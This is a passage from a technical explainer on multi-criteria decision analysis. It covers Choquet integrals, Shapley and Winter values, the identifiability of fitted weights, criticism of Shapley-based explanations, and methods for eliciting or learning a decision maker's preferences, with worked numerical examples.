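The sorted formula gives the same results. In the matching capacity, each single criterion has weight 0.2, position and completeness together have weight 0.8, and each of the other two pairs has weight 0.4. For A, all three criteria reach 0.2, so the first stretch counts in full and adds 0.2. Only position and heading reach 0.8, so the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Only one criterion reaches 0.9, so the last stretch adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the total is 0.46.

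Two systems from the previous section also change places: D, which has perfect position accuracy and is mediocre on the other criteria, and the system halfway between A and C.

| System | Position, heading, completeness | Weighted sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Halfway between A and C | 0.6, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
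| D | 1.0, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

B now leads, and the halfway system beats both A and C, which is impossible under a weighted sum. Raising completeness from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.24 to the score of a system with a position accuracy of 0.9, but only 0.08 if the position accuracy is 0.2. D has dropped from first place but still scores fairly well, because a minimum term penalises a weakness without disqualifying the system, so a buyer who wants a veto has to add it separately.

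A 2-additive model needs one number for each criterion and one for each pair, minus one because the total is fixed. For ten criteria, that is 54 numbers, compared with 1,022 for the general model. But a 2-additive model can't represent an effect that appears only when three criteria are combined.

### Trees of criteria

Even 54 numbers are too many for most people to hold in mind. Bresson and colleagues, citing George Miller's work on working memory, say that decision makers hardly ever handle more than nine concepts at once. The usual remedy is a hierarchical Choquet integral, which combines small groups of criteria first and then combines the results.

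Their example is a company buying a car. It looks at six criteria: buying price, maintenance cost, number of doors, passenger capacity, boot size and safety. The tree has four nodes:

- Overall price combines buying price and maintenance cost.
- Comfort combines doors, passenger capacity and boot size.
- Technical properties combine comfort and safety.
- The final score combines overall price and technical properties.

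Each node has its own capacity and computes a Choquet integral of the values just below it. Three nodes have two inputs and 2² − 2 = 2 parameters each. Comfort has three inputs and 2³ − 2 = 6 parameters. The tree therefore has 12 parameters, whereas a flat model, which is a single Choquet integral over all six criteria, has 62.

Much of this saving disappears if the flat model is also 2-additive, because it then has 20 parameters, compared with 11 for a 2-additive tree. The larger benefit of the tree is that it is easier to interpret. If two cars get similar final scores, the company can look one level down and find that one is cheaper and the other technically better, then look further down to see why.

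The number of parameters that a tree avoids grows quickly with the number of criteria. *Explanation with the Winter value* (2022) describes a model for monitoring passenger satisfaction on a metro line. It applies four measures (punctuality, cancelled trains, regularity and travel time) to three segments of the line, at peak and off-peak hours, which makes 24 criteria. A flat model would need almost 16.8 million parameters, but this one needs 50 because it arranges the criteria in a tree that splits by hour, then by segment, then into planned schedule and train travel.

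A tree also excludes some preferences. In the car tree, boot size can affect the value of a low price only through comfort and then through technical properties. The tree can't represent a company that cares about safety in all cars but about boot size only in expensive ones, because if boot size has no effect on the top node's score for cheap cars, safety has none either. Trees as a class can represent more than flat models, as Bresson and colleagues say, since a flat model is a tree with one node. But an analyst works with one particular tree, whose branches somebody has to justify.

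### How much each criterion counts

In a weighted sum, the weight of a criterion is a single number. In a Choquet integral, position accuracy has a weight alone, another next to completeness and another next to heading. The Shapley value averages over these situations. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among the players. For criterion i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ μ(K ∪ {i}) − μ(K) ]

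where the sum runs over all groups K that don't contain i, and |K| is the number of criteria in K. The factorials have a simple reading. Let the criteria join one at a time in random order, and note how much the group's weight rises when i joins. The Shapley value is the average rise.

The three criteria can be added in six possible orders. Position accuracy adds 0.2 in the three orders where it comes before completeness and 0.6 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for heading and 0.4 for completeness. These averages, the Shapley values, equal the weights of the earlier additive model, but that model tied A with B and the new one puts B ahead by 0.14, so Shapley values alone don't determine a ranking.

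What they leave out is the interaction. For a pair of criteria i and j, the interaction index is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ μ(K ∪ {i, j}) − μ(K ∪ {i}) − μ(K ∪ {j}) + μ(K) ]

with the sum over all groups K that contain neither. The second bracket measures how much more the two add together than they add separately. A positive index means complementarity and a negative one substitutability. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria*, give the general version for groups of any size. For position and completeness the index is 0.4, and for the other two pairs it is 0.

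In a 2-additive model both formulas become short. The Shapley value is φᵢ = wᵢ + ½Σ(pᵢⱼ + qᵢⱼ), since each pair term divides its weight equally between its two members, and the interaction index is Iᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ. Together they describe the whole model, because one can rewrite the Choquet integral as

C(u) = Σ φᵢuᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|

This form is probably the easiest to explain to a buyer. It starts from the ordinary weighted sum and subtracts a penalty for imbalance between complementary criteria. For the tracking systems, the penalty is 0.2 times the gap between position and completeness, so A loses 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, C loses 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and B loses nothing. For substitutable criteria, the index is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus for specialising.

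Analysts also use the Shapley calculation to explain the difference between two options. They change one criterion at a time from A's value to B's, in every possible order, and average each criterion's effect. Completeness contributes +0.24 to B's lead, position −0.06 and heading −0.04, which adds up to 0.14.

Criteria arranged in a tree need a different calculation. Suppose another buyer defines accuracy as the minimum of position and heading, and the final score as the minimum of accuracy and completeness. The score is then the lowest of position, heading and completeness, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, and accuracy gets a total of ⅔ from its two criteria. But looking only at the top node, which takes the minimum of two values, would give accuracy ½.

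The Winter value removes this conflict by applying the Shapley value at each level in turn. In the random orders, the criteria under one node now join together, without outsiders in between. To explain the change from one option to another, follow the path from the top of the tree down to criterion i. Let K₁ be any subset of the siblings of the first node on this path below the top, K₂ any subset of the siblings of the second, and so on to Kₜ, a subset of the siblings of i itself. Then

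Winter value of i = Σ s(K₁) … s(Kₜ) × [ v(K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₜ ∪ {i}) − v(K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₜ) ]

Here s(K) is the same factorial weight as before, with n replaced by the number of siblings, including the node on the path. The function v gives the final score when all criteria under the listed nodes have the second option's values and the rest have the first option's. The formula also works for an intermediate node if the path stops there. For a criterion's overall importance, where the first option has 0 on every criterion and the second has 1, the formula reduces to the product of the Shapley values along the path. In the example, completeness gets ½, and position and heading get ½ × ½ = ¼ each.

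With this value, a metro supervisor can see whether peak hours, one segment or one measure made today worse than a day last month. The number of terms in its calculation grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so *Explanation with the Winter value* proposes an exact algorithm that skips the parts where the answer is already certain. The algorithm was much faster than the earlier method on many randomly generated trees of 2-additive models, but in the worst case it can skip nothing.

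### Can the weights be read as the expert's strategy?

An expert who looks at a fitted model would like to say whether it matches how she decides, but her answer means little if quite different parameters describe the same behaviour. A model family is identifiable if any given input-output behaviour has only one set of parameters. In Labreuche's example of straight lines, the family y = ax + b is identifiable, but y = abx isn't, since a = 3, b = 4 and a = 6, b = 2 both give y = 12x.

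The weights on minimum and maximum terms fail this test. For any two values, the minimum plus the maximum equals their sum, so an analyst can move weight between the terms without changing any score. Take two criteria and these two sets of weights:

| | Single weights | Minimum | Maximum | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 |
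| Second version | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both give 0.7 times the lower value plus 0.3 times the higher one. A reader of the second version might conclude that the expert sees the criteria partly as substitutes, but nothing in the first version suggests this. The capacity, the Shapley values and the interaction index are the same in both. An analyst should therefore report those, or move weight into the single terms until each pair has zero weight on either its minimum or its maximum. Labreuche's slides use the weight on the minimum, where there is one, as the interaction index. That is correct only after the weight has been moved, and for the second version as written it would give 0.5 instead of 0.4.

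The capacity is unique because an option with value 1 on some group of criteria and 0 on the rest has a score equal to that group's weight. Bresson and colleagues extended this uniqueness result to trees in 2021. They assume that the marginal value functions are continuous, are smooth except at a few points and run from 0 to 1, and that every criterion affects the score. Under these assumptions, if two models with the same tree give every option the same score, their capacities and marginal value functions are identical.

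Their main theorem covers the tree as well. The proof uses the points where the score changes slope. Let node 4 have the value a₄ = ½a₁ + ½min(a₁, a₂), and let the final score be ½a₃ + ½min(a₃, a₄). The slope changes where a₁ = a₂, where a₁ = a₃ and where (a₁ + a₂)/2 = a₃. The last equation has criteria 1 and 2 on one side and only criterion 3 on the other, which shows that 1 and 2 share a branch. An algorithm can rebuild the tree from such equations. Ovchinnikov showed in 2002 that networks of Choquet integrals aren't identifiable in general, so the result depends on the restriction to trees.

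It also requires two assumptions about the form a node's Choquet integral takes when written as a weighted sum of minimums. Every Choquet integral can be written as exactly one such sum, though some weights may be negative.

The first assumption, H1, is that the minimums link all the inputs of a node, directly or through a chain. The node ½min(a₁, a₂) + ½min(a₃, a₄) violates it because no minimum links the first two inputs to the last two. A different tree computes the same function, with one node for min(a₁, a₂), another for min(a₃, a₄), and a top node that averages them.

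The second, H2, is that every node has at least two terms in this form, so no node can be a plain minimum. If node 4 were min(a₁, a₂) and the final score were ½a₃ + ½min(a₃, a₄), then a flat model without node 4 would give the same score, ½a₃ + ½min(a₁, a₂, a₃).

H2 is slightly too weak as printed. A plain maximum of two values equals a₁ + a₂ − min(a₁, a₂), which has three terms and links both inputs, so it satisfies H1 and H2. But max(max(a₁, a₂), a₃) and max(a₁, a₂, a₃) are the same function with two different trees, so the theorem needs a condition that also excludes plain maximums.

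The conditions exclude some of the most readable models, although Bresson and colleagues say they make sense to a human decision maker and don't conflict with readability. Every weighted sum violates H1. The tracking model above also violates it, because heading doesn't interact with the other two criteria. The analyst could get the same scores by combining position and completeness first and giving the result a weight of 0.8. The choice of tree doesn't change the importance of the criteria in that model. It does for the buyer who takes the lowest of the three values, where completeness has an importance of ⅓ in the flat version and ½ in the tree. With plain minimums, then, the explanation can depend on a tree that data could not confirm.

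A more practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes the complete function, with a score for every possible option. An expert in an interview compares a few. Mayag and Bouyssou show the consequences with a classic example, in which a dean compares four students with marks out of 20:

| Subject | Student a | Student b | Student c | Student d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
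| Statistics | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Language | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

For students who are good at mathematics, the dean cares more about language and prefers b to a. For those who are weak at it, the dean cares more about statistics and prefers c to d. No additive model can represent these preferences, because the two students in each pair have the same mathematics mark and the pairs differ only in that mark. Mayag and Bouyssou list nine 2-additive capacities that can. In one, the only interaction is a complementarity between mathematics and language (index 0.75), and the two subjects are equally important. In another, the only interaction is a redundancy between mathematics and statistics (−0.5), and language is half as important as mathematics. Either capacity could support a convincing account of the dean's strategy, and both fit the dean's answers equally well.

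They conclude that an analyst should interpret an interaction only if it has the same sign in every capacity that fits the answers, which a linear program can check. More questions help, and with a continuous range of options the capacity becomes unique. But analysts often ask about all-or-nothing options, which are satisfactory on some criteria and neutral on the rest. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues prove that if the expert strictly prefers one option to the other in every comparison of this kind, and a Choquet integral fits her answers, then one with only positive interactions fits them too. The analyst therefore can't establish from these answers that two criteria are substitutes. Ties can establish this, as when the house buyer finds a house near the centre, near public transport or near both equally good, and better than one near neither, which only a negative interaction can explain.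 Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues expect ties to be much less common than strict preferences unless someone designs the options to produce them.

Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, consider it meaningless to ask a decision maker for all the parameters of a 2-additive model, because there are too many and they are hard to interpret. The European innovation index they study has 27 indicators, so the model needs 27 values for single indicators and 351 for pairs. An expert who couldn't have stated a parameter is poorly placed to judge whether it reflects her preferences. She can still check what follows from it, such as whether better completeness is worth three times as much to her when the positions are accurate.

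So the parameters are a fair description of how an expert trades criteria off, provided that the analyst reports the unique ones and has asked enough questions to determine them. They don't describe the mental steps by which she reaches her judgments. For models fitted to data, Bresson and colleagues leave open whether two models with nearly the same scores must also have nearly the same parameters.

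### The objection to Shapley values

Shapley values are also one of the most common ways to explain machine-learning models, usually with the SHAP tool, but this use has drawn heavy criticism. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares them with a logical notion of relevance. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. The paper shows that an irrelevant input can have a nonzero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

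The first of these failures can occur with only two criteria. Suppose a buyer accepts any system that is good on position or on completeness, and one system is good on position alone. Its position guarantees acceptance, so completeness is irrelevant. The usual calculation, however, works with average outputs. If each criterion is independently good half the time, the average chance of acceptance is ¾. Learning that position is good raises it to 1, and learning only that completeness is poor lowers it to ½. Averaging each criterion's effect over the two orders in which they can be learned gives position ⅜ and completeness −⅛.

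A defender of Shapley values could accept this result because poor completeness did lower the system's chances, which the −⅛ reflects, and the logical notion concerns a different question. This defense is less convincing when a relevant input gets a value of zero, since a person who trusts the number will then overlook that input.

The critics answer several other objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One is that their examples are small and artificial. They respond that some of the failures are evident from the function itself, but how often such functions occur in practice is still an open question, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists for further research. Another objection is that there are several definitions of Shapley values for machine learning, and the results concern only one. This objection has since gained support. *Explainability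 is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept fundamentally flawed, arguing that some groups of inputs shouldn't count at all. The overview *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) more narrowly describes flaws in the most commonly used definition, and stresses that each way of assigning a number to every group of inputs leads to different Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula but changes those numbers, so that an input gets credit only when it completes a set that guarantees the prediction.

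In MCDA the capacity already gives a weight to every group of criteria, so computing Shapley values doesn't require choosing those weights, averaging over a population or guessing how inputs correlate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that in one common variant of the Shapley calculation used in machine learning, an input that never changes the output can still get credit. With a capacity, a criterion's Shapley value is zero exactly when adding it never changes any group's weight, because adding a criterion can't lower a group's weight and so positive and negative effects can't cancel out.

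The objection also applies to sorting. If the minimum score for acceptance were 0.45, system B would pass with 0.48 even if its heading accuracy were zero, so heading would not affect the verdict. In the Shapley calculation, heading still accounts for 0.12 of B's score of 0.60. Both statements are correct, but a supplier who asks why B passed needs to know that B would have passed whatever its heading accuracy.

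Another criticism applies fully to MCDA. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that games with identical Shapley values can differ in the best order for adding players, and attributes this to Shapley's linearity axiom, which makes too many different games indistinguishable. The two models of the tracking systems are a small example, since they have identical Shapley values but different winners. In a 2-additive model, the analyst can fix the problem by also reporting the interaction indices. With interactions among more than two criteria, or with several nodes in a tree, a short list of importance values always omits something.

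## Obtaining an expert's preferences from questions and past decisions

The examples so far used assumed weights for the buyer. In practice, an analyst either asks her for them or, as Ersek Uyanık recommends, infers them from her judgements of whole options.

### Asking for weights and values

In swing weighting, the buyer judges how much it matters to raise each criterion from the bottom of its scale to the top, instead of answering "How important is position accuracy?" She imagines a system at the bottom of every scale and says which criterion she would raise to the top first. That improvement gets 100 points, and she rates the other improvements against it. If she gives 100 points each to position and completeness and 50 to heading, dividing by the total of 250 gives the earlier weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

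In a matching question, the respondent states a trade-off instead. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which two options differ on only two criteria. The analyst fixes three of the four values, and the respondent supplies the fourth so that she likes both options equally. A chain of such questions also reveals the shape of her curve for a criterion. Suppose the buyer would just accept the same loss of position accuracy for a rise in completeness from 0.2 to 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.45, or from 0.45 to 0.7. The three rises are worth the same to her although each is larger than the last, so her curve for completeness flattens towards the top.

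In MACBETH, a method that Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s, the decision maker uses words instead of numbers to describe the difference in attractiveness between two levels: none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. AHP converts such words into fixed ratios, whereas MACBETH only requires that a "strong" difference be larger than a "moderate" one. If going from low to medium completeness is a strong improvement and going from medium to high is a moderate one, then medium must lie more than halfway up the value scale. A linear programme (a routine for optimising a sum under linear constraints) computes a value for medium that fits these answers, and the decision maker can adjust it within the permitted range. If she calls the step from low to high "weak" but the step from low to medium "moderate", no scale fits, and she has to revise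 an answer.

All these answers depend partly on how the analyst sets up the question. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that people give a criterion more total weight when the analyst splits it into parts. Suppose the analyst splits completeness into two criteria, one for commercial aircraft and one for recreational aircraft. The buyer still gives position 100 points and heading 50, but gives the two new criteria 80 and 70. The total weight of completeness rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If each system covers both kinds of traffic equally well, C now scores 0.63, B 0.60 and A 0.53. C moves from last place to first, although nobody has learned anything new about the systems.

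Von Nitzsch and Weber found in 1993 that people also adjust weights too little when the range of a criterion changes. An analyst can guard against both effects by asking for the same weight in two ways and showing the buyer any discrepancy. The buyer then has to decide for herself which answer she stands by.

### Working backwards from judgements

Preference disaggregation starts from judgements about options and looks for a model that would produce them. Its best-known method is UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982. UTA uses an additive value model with curves made of straight segments. Its unknowns are the increments in value across each segment. All increments are at least 0, which makes the model monotone, and they add up to 1. The weight of a criterion is the sum of its increments.

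For example, let completeness have one segment from 0 to 0.5 with increment d₁ and another from 0.5 to 1 with increment d₂. A completeness of 0.6 lies a fifth of the way along the second segment, so it is worth d₁ + 0.2d₂. Every score is therefore a sum of unknowns, each multiplied by a known number, so every judgement becomes a linear constraint.

With one segment per criterion, only the three weights are unknown, and the problem is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the buyer says that she prefers B to A and B to C. B scores 0.6 under any weights, so her judgements mean:

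- B over A: 0.9w₁ + 0.8w₂ + 0.2w₃ < 0.6
- B over C: 0.3w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.9w₃ < 0.6

To allow for mistakes, the analyst adds an error to each constraint and has a linear programme make the total error as small as possible:

minimise e₁ + e₂, subject to
U(B) − U(A) + e₁ ≥ 0.01
U(B) − U(C) + e₂ ≥ 0.01

The errors and weights can't be negative, the weights add up to 1, and the 0.01 is a small margin that keeps a preference from becoming a tie. (Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos attach the errors to the options' scores instead of the judgements.) Here the total error is 0, because some weights, such as 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, satisfy both judgements.

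Suppose the buyer adds that she prefers the system halfway between A and C, at (0.6, 0.65, 0.55), to B. She is only trading a little completeness for a little more heading accuracy. Straight curves can't reproduce this preference, because they always give the halfway system the average of A's and C's scores, and both score less than B. The smallest possible error is 0.02, all of it on the new judgement.

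The analyst could ask her to reconsider, or could allow nonlinear curves. With the square-root curves from earlier and weights of 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33, the halfway system scores 0.777, B 0.775, A 0.760 and C 0.747. These scores are consistent with all three judgements. More flexible curves can explain judgements that looked contradictory, but they can also fit a careless answer, and the analyst can't tell from the fit alone which has happened.

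### What the answers leave open

The two original judgements allow any weight on position between 0.25 and about 0.57. The weight on heading can be anything up to 0.375, and completeness can have between 0.375 and 0.5. These ranges leave the order of A and C open:

| Weights on position, heading, completeness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| 0.52, 0.04, 0.44 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.572 |

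If the analyst's software happens to return the first row, the report to the buyer will rank C above A, although nothing she said supports that.

Robust ordinal regression, which Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński introduced in 2008, uses all compatible models instead of picking one. One option is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as well in every compatible model, and possibly preferred if it does so in at least one. The analyst checks this by finding the smallest and largest difference between the two options' scores across these models. A's score can be almost 0.05 below C's or up to about 0.04 above it, so each is possibly preferred to the other, but neither is necessarily preferred. B is necessarily preferred to the halfway system, although the buyer never compared the two.

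A related method, stochastic ordinal regression, measures how often a conclusion holds across the compatible weights. C beats A in about 54% of cases if all these weights are equally likely, but the buyer never made that assumption.

Whether one option necessarily beats another also depends on the family of models. B beats the halfway system under every additive model that fits the two judgements and whose curves are straight lines, but the square-root model above also fits them and reverses the order. An analyst who allows more kinds of curve gets fewer but safer necessary conclusions.

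### Choosing the next question

Analysts can collect all the judgements in one batch or choose each question in the light of earlier answers. One way to choose is minimax regret. The regret of an option is the most the buyer could lose by taking it, over all compatible models and all rival options:

regret(x) = max [U(y) − U(x)]

Before the first question, any weights are possible. If only completeness mattered, C would beat A by 0.7, so A's regret is 0.7. If only position mattered, A would beat C by 0.6, so C's regret is 0.6. B has the smallest regret because it can lose to either by at most 0.3. The analyst asks the buyer to compare B with a rival that might beat it by that much, such as A. She prefers B, and when the analyst then asks about C, she prefers B again. B's regret is now 0, so the questions stop. The order of A and C is still unknown, but it no longer affects the purchase.

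*An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (Li, Zhang and Pedrycz, 2024) mentions that Benabbou and colleagues used minimax regret in 2017 to find the capacity of a Choquet integral. Because a capacity has many parameters, skipping the irrelevant ones greatly reduces the number of questions.

The method is fragile because each answer permanently rules out models. Suppose the buyer's true weights are 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36, under which A scores 0.63 and B 0.60, but she hurriedly answers that she prefers B. This answer rules out her true weights. The analyst will report a regret of 0 for B when the real loss is about 0.03, and no later question will check the answer. If further answers contradict the first, there may be no compatible model left.

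Li and colleagues deal with contradictions by adding error terms like those in UTA. At each step, they look for a sorting model that separates the categories as clearly as possible while keeping the total error small, then ask the decision maker to classify the option whose classification would be most informative. They also allow curves that rise and then fall, which suits criteria where middle values are best but gives up the guarantee of monotonicity. For MR-Sort, *Interactive Elicitation of a Majority Rule Sorting Model with Maximum Margin Optimization* likewise proposes asking the decision maker to classify one informative option at a time.

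The most informative options to ask about tend to lie close to the border between two categories, where people are least sure of their judgments. This may create a tension that better algorithms can't remove.

### Learning from many noisy decisions

A bank that fits a model to thousands of old loan files has to treat contradictions as noise, which calls for a model that predicts probabilities. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, converts a weighted sum into the probability of a yes. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Choquistic Regression*, replaced the weighted sum with a Choquet integral C(x):

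P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(C(x) − β)))

β is the score at which acceptance and rejection are equally likely, and γ determines how sharply the probability changes around it. With β = 0.5 and the earlier Choquet scores of 0.60 for B and 0.46 for C, a γ of 20 gives B an 88% chance of acceptance and C a 31% chance. With a γ of 100, B is almost certain to be accepted and C has a 2% chance. Fitting selects the capacity, β and γ that make the recorded decisions most probable, while keeping the capacity monotone.

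The method's main test used nine public data sets, with outcomes converted to yes or no. Each figure below is the percentage of wrong predictions on the held-back fifth of the data, averaged over 100 random splits. The last column gives the best result among four more flexible methods.

| Data set | Cases | Logistic regression | Choquistic regression | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Den Bosch | 120 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
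| Computer processors | 209 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 286 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| Car fuel consumption | 392 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Employee selection | 488 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Mammography | 961 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Acceptance of job applicants | 1,000 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Lecturer evaluation | 1,000 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

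Choquistic regression made the fewest errors on seven of the nine data sets. Interactions between criteria clearly matter in the data on processors and car evaluation, but they hardly matter in the data on job applicants, where the weighted sum is almost as good.

These results come from a version that also chose, by testing on part of the training data, how large a group of criteria could have its own weight. Without that limit, the error on the house data rose from 14.2% to 21.9%, well above that of plain logistic regression. A full capacity on eight criteria has 254 free weights, and there were only 120 houses. The fitted values of γ ranged from about 8 for the job applicants, where people gave subjective judgements, to about 690 for the processors.

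Giving up monotonicity is another way to gain flexibility. *The Choquet Kernel for Monotone Data*, by Fallah Tehrani, Strickert and Hüllermeier, uses a mathematical shortcut that accounts for every group of criteria without listing them all. The method's error was 12.0% on the house data and 5.1% on employee selection, but only about 89% and 99% of the monotonicity conditions held. The house model could therefore sometimes give a house a lower score after an improvement.

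*Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* used the same nine sources in 2019, mostly with more than two categories. It compared three models: UTADIS (the sorting version of UTA), a Choquet integral, and an additive model with bonuses and penalties for pairs of criteria. Their accuracies were 82.5%, 85.3% and 87.5% respectively on the house data, and 71.1%, 72.9% and 75.5% on breast cancer. Always guessing the more common breast cancer outcome would be right 70.5% of the time, so the models improved on that by only 0.6 to 5 percentage points.

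The same paper applied its bonus-and-penalty model to the Polish science ministry's sorting of 993 research units into four classes. For the humanities and social sciences, the best additive model without interactions agreed with the ministry on 95.6% of held-back units. Two ways of writing the interactions raised this to 96.0% and 95.9%, but they describe different policies. In the first, scientific activity partly substitutes for material effects, and scientific potential for non-material effects. In the second, scientific activity and non-material effects reinforce each other, while potential and material effects are partly redundant. Nearly equal accuracy therefore isn't enough to identify the ministry's strategy, because the interpretation depends on the choice of formula.

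MR-Sort is a simpler model, but learning it is computationally harder. If the analyst knows the limit profile, she knows which criteria each past option passes and can find the weights with a linear programme. Otherwise, she must also work out which criteria each option passes, which for 100 options and five criteria means 500 yes-or-no unknowns for a single profile. In a paper on MR-Sort with vetoes, Sobrie, Mousseau and Pirlot say that beyond about 100 examples, only heuristics (methods that search for a good answer without guaranteeing the best one) finish in reasonable time.

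One heuristic for learning MR-Sort models alternates between finding weights for given profiles and shifting the profiles to correct wrong assignments. *Learning monotone preferences using a majority rule sorting model* (Sobrie, Mousseau and Pirlot, 2019) presents MR-Sort as a general way to learn monotone sorting rules from data. *Improving preference learning for MR-Sort using GPU* (Cabaret, Jacques and Mousseau, 2022) returns to the same heuristic because exact methods still required too much computation. *Modeling and Learning of Hierarchical Decision Models* (Hüllermeier, 2022) extends learning from data to trees of Choquet integrals.

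### Fewer criteria, response times and mixed groups

In *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) question UTA's assumption that the decision maker uses every criterion, because people comparing complicated options attend to only some of their features. Their method switches each criterion on or off, and looks for a model that fits the judgements with few criteria and few bends in its curves. It also lists every set of criteria that can explain all the judgements but no longer could if any one criterion were removed. A criterion in all these sets is "core", and one in none of them is "redundant".

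For the tracking systems with straight curves, the judgements "B over A" and "B over C" have only one such set, position and completeness, so both are core and heading is redundant. But the same judgements are compatible with a weight of up to 0.375 on heading. "Redundant" means only that the analyst doesn't need heading to explain what the buyer has said so far. Dropping heading from the model on that basis without asking her would be a mistake.

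Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, get more information out of each comparison. They had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. In one version of their model, the expected response time is

exp(−c₂ − c₁|U(a) − U(b)|)

so when c₁ is positive, people decide faster when the options differ more in value. A quick answer suggests a clear preference and a slow one a close call. A long look at a criterion counts as a sign that it matters. Jiang and colleagues report that models with this information matched the participants' preferences better than models without it.

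Looking times seem harder to interpret reliably than response times, since someone may stare at a data allowance because it is confusing. The formula for the choices sets the probability of preferring a to b at exp(U(a)) / (exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b))). With scores between 0 and 1, even the best possible option has a surprisingly low 73% chance of being preferred to the worst. Choquistic regression avoids this by estimating the scaling parameter γ from the data.

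Auriau and colleagues put each matching question to two people and receive both answers without names. In their example, a car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, and the question is what price would make a 400 km version equally attractive. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, one from a commuter and one from a long-distance traveller. There are 512 ways to divide ten such pairs of answers between two people.

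Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions can recover both people's value functions. The endpoints of the segments on two criteria form a grid, and within one cell of it each person trades the criteria off at a constant rate. Questions inside a cell reveal the two rates but not whose they are. Questions that cross into a neighbouring cell show which rates on the two sides belong to the same person.

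The proof requires exact answers, known segment ends and two people who both answer every question. A bank's loan files meet none of these conditions, because each officer saw different applicants and recorded only a yes or a no. The result is still relevant to the bank because it shows that mixing two people's answers doesn't by itself prevent us from recovering their preferences, so the obstacle is the noise and the poor questions.

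### Finding preferences or forming them

Jiang and colleagues assume that the decision maker has an underlying value function and answers according to it. The theorem about two anonymous people relies on the same assumption. But Roy's school expects the questions to change her preferences, and Zhou and colleagues expect her to add, change or withdraw judgements during the process.

The splitting effect favours the second view, at least for exact weights. If the buyer gives completeness a weight of 0.4 in one layout and 0.5 in another, it is hard to say which weight she held beforehand. But she didn't make up all her preferences on the spot. She would reject a dominated system in any layout, and she may always have known that missing half the traffic is unacceptable. An analyst can find out how many of her preferences are stable by asking the same question in different forms or on different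 days.

How many questions to ask depends partly on whether the buyer already has preferences or forms them while answering. If she already has them, every question takes up her time, and minimax regret is attractive because it needs so few. But if the questions help her work out what she wants, stopping after two may cut her thinking short.

When a model is fitted to past decisions, nobody reconsiders them, and the model learns whatever habits they contain. Occasional slips do limited harm because they point in different directions and mostly average out, but consistent mistakes remain. Suppose a bank's officers have always underrated applicants with seasonal incomes. A model fitted to their decisions will give seasonal income a low value, and nobody can tell from the files whether this was a policy or an error. If it was an error, any files held back for testing will contain it too, so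 a model that copies it will score higher than one that corrects it.

The form of an MCDA model prevents it from reproducing some errors. If an officer once rejected an applicant who was better on every criterion than one she accepted, no monotone model can reproduce both decisions. A readable model also lets a manager notice the low value it gives seasonal income and ask about it. But the bank needs evidence from outside the decisions, such as repayment records, to find out whether that value is a mistake. It has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so it has the least evidence about those its officers may have wrongly rejected.

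## How these models serve high-stakes decisions

A bank manager can question the low value a model gives to seasonal income only if she can see that value. The main argument for using MCDA in high-stakes work is that it lets people see and question such values.

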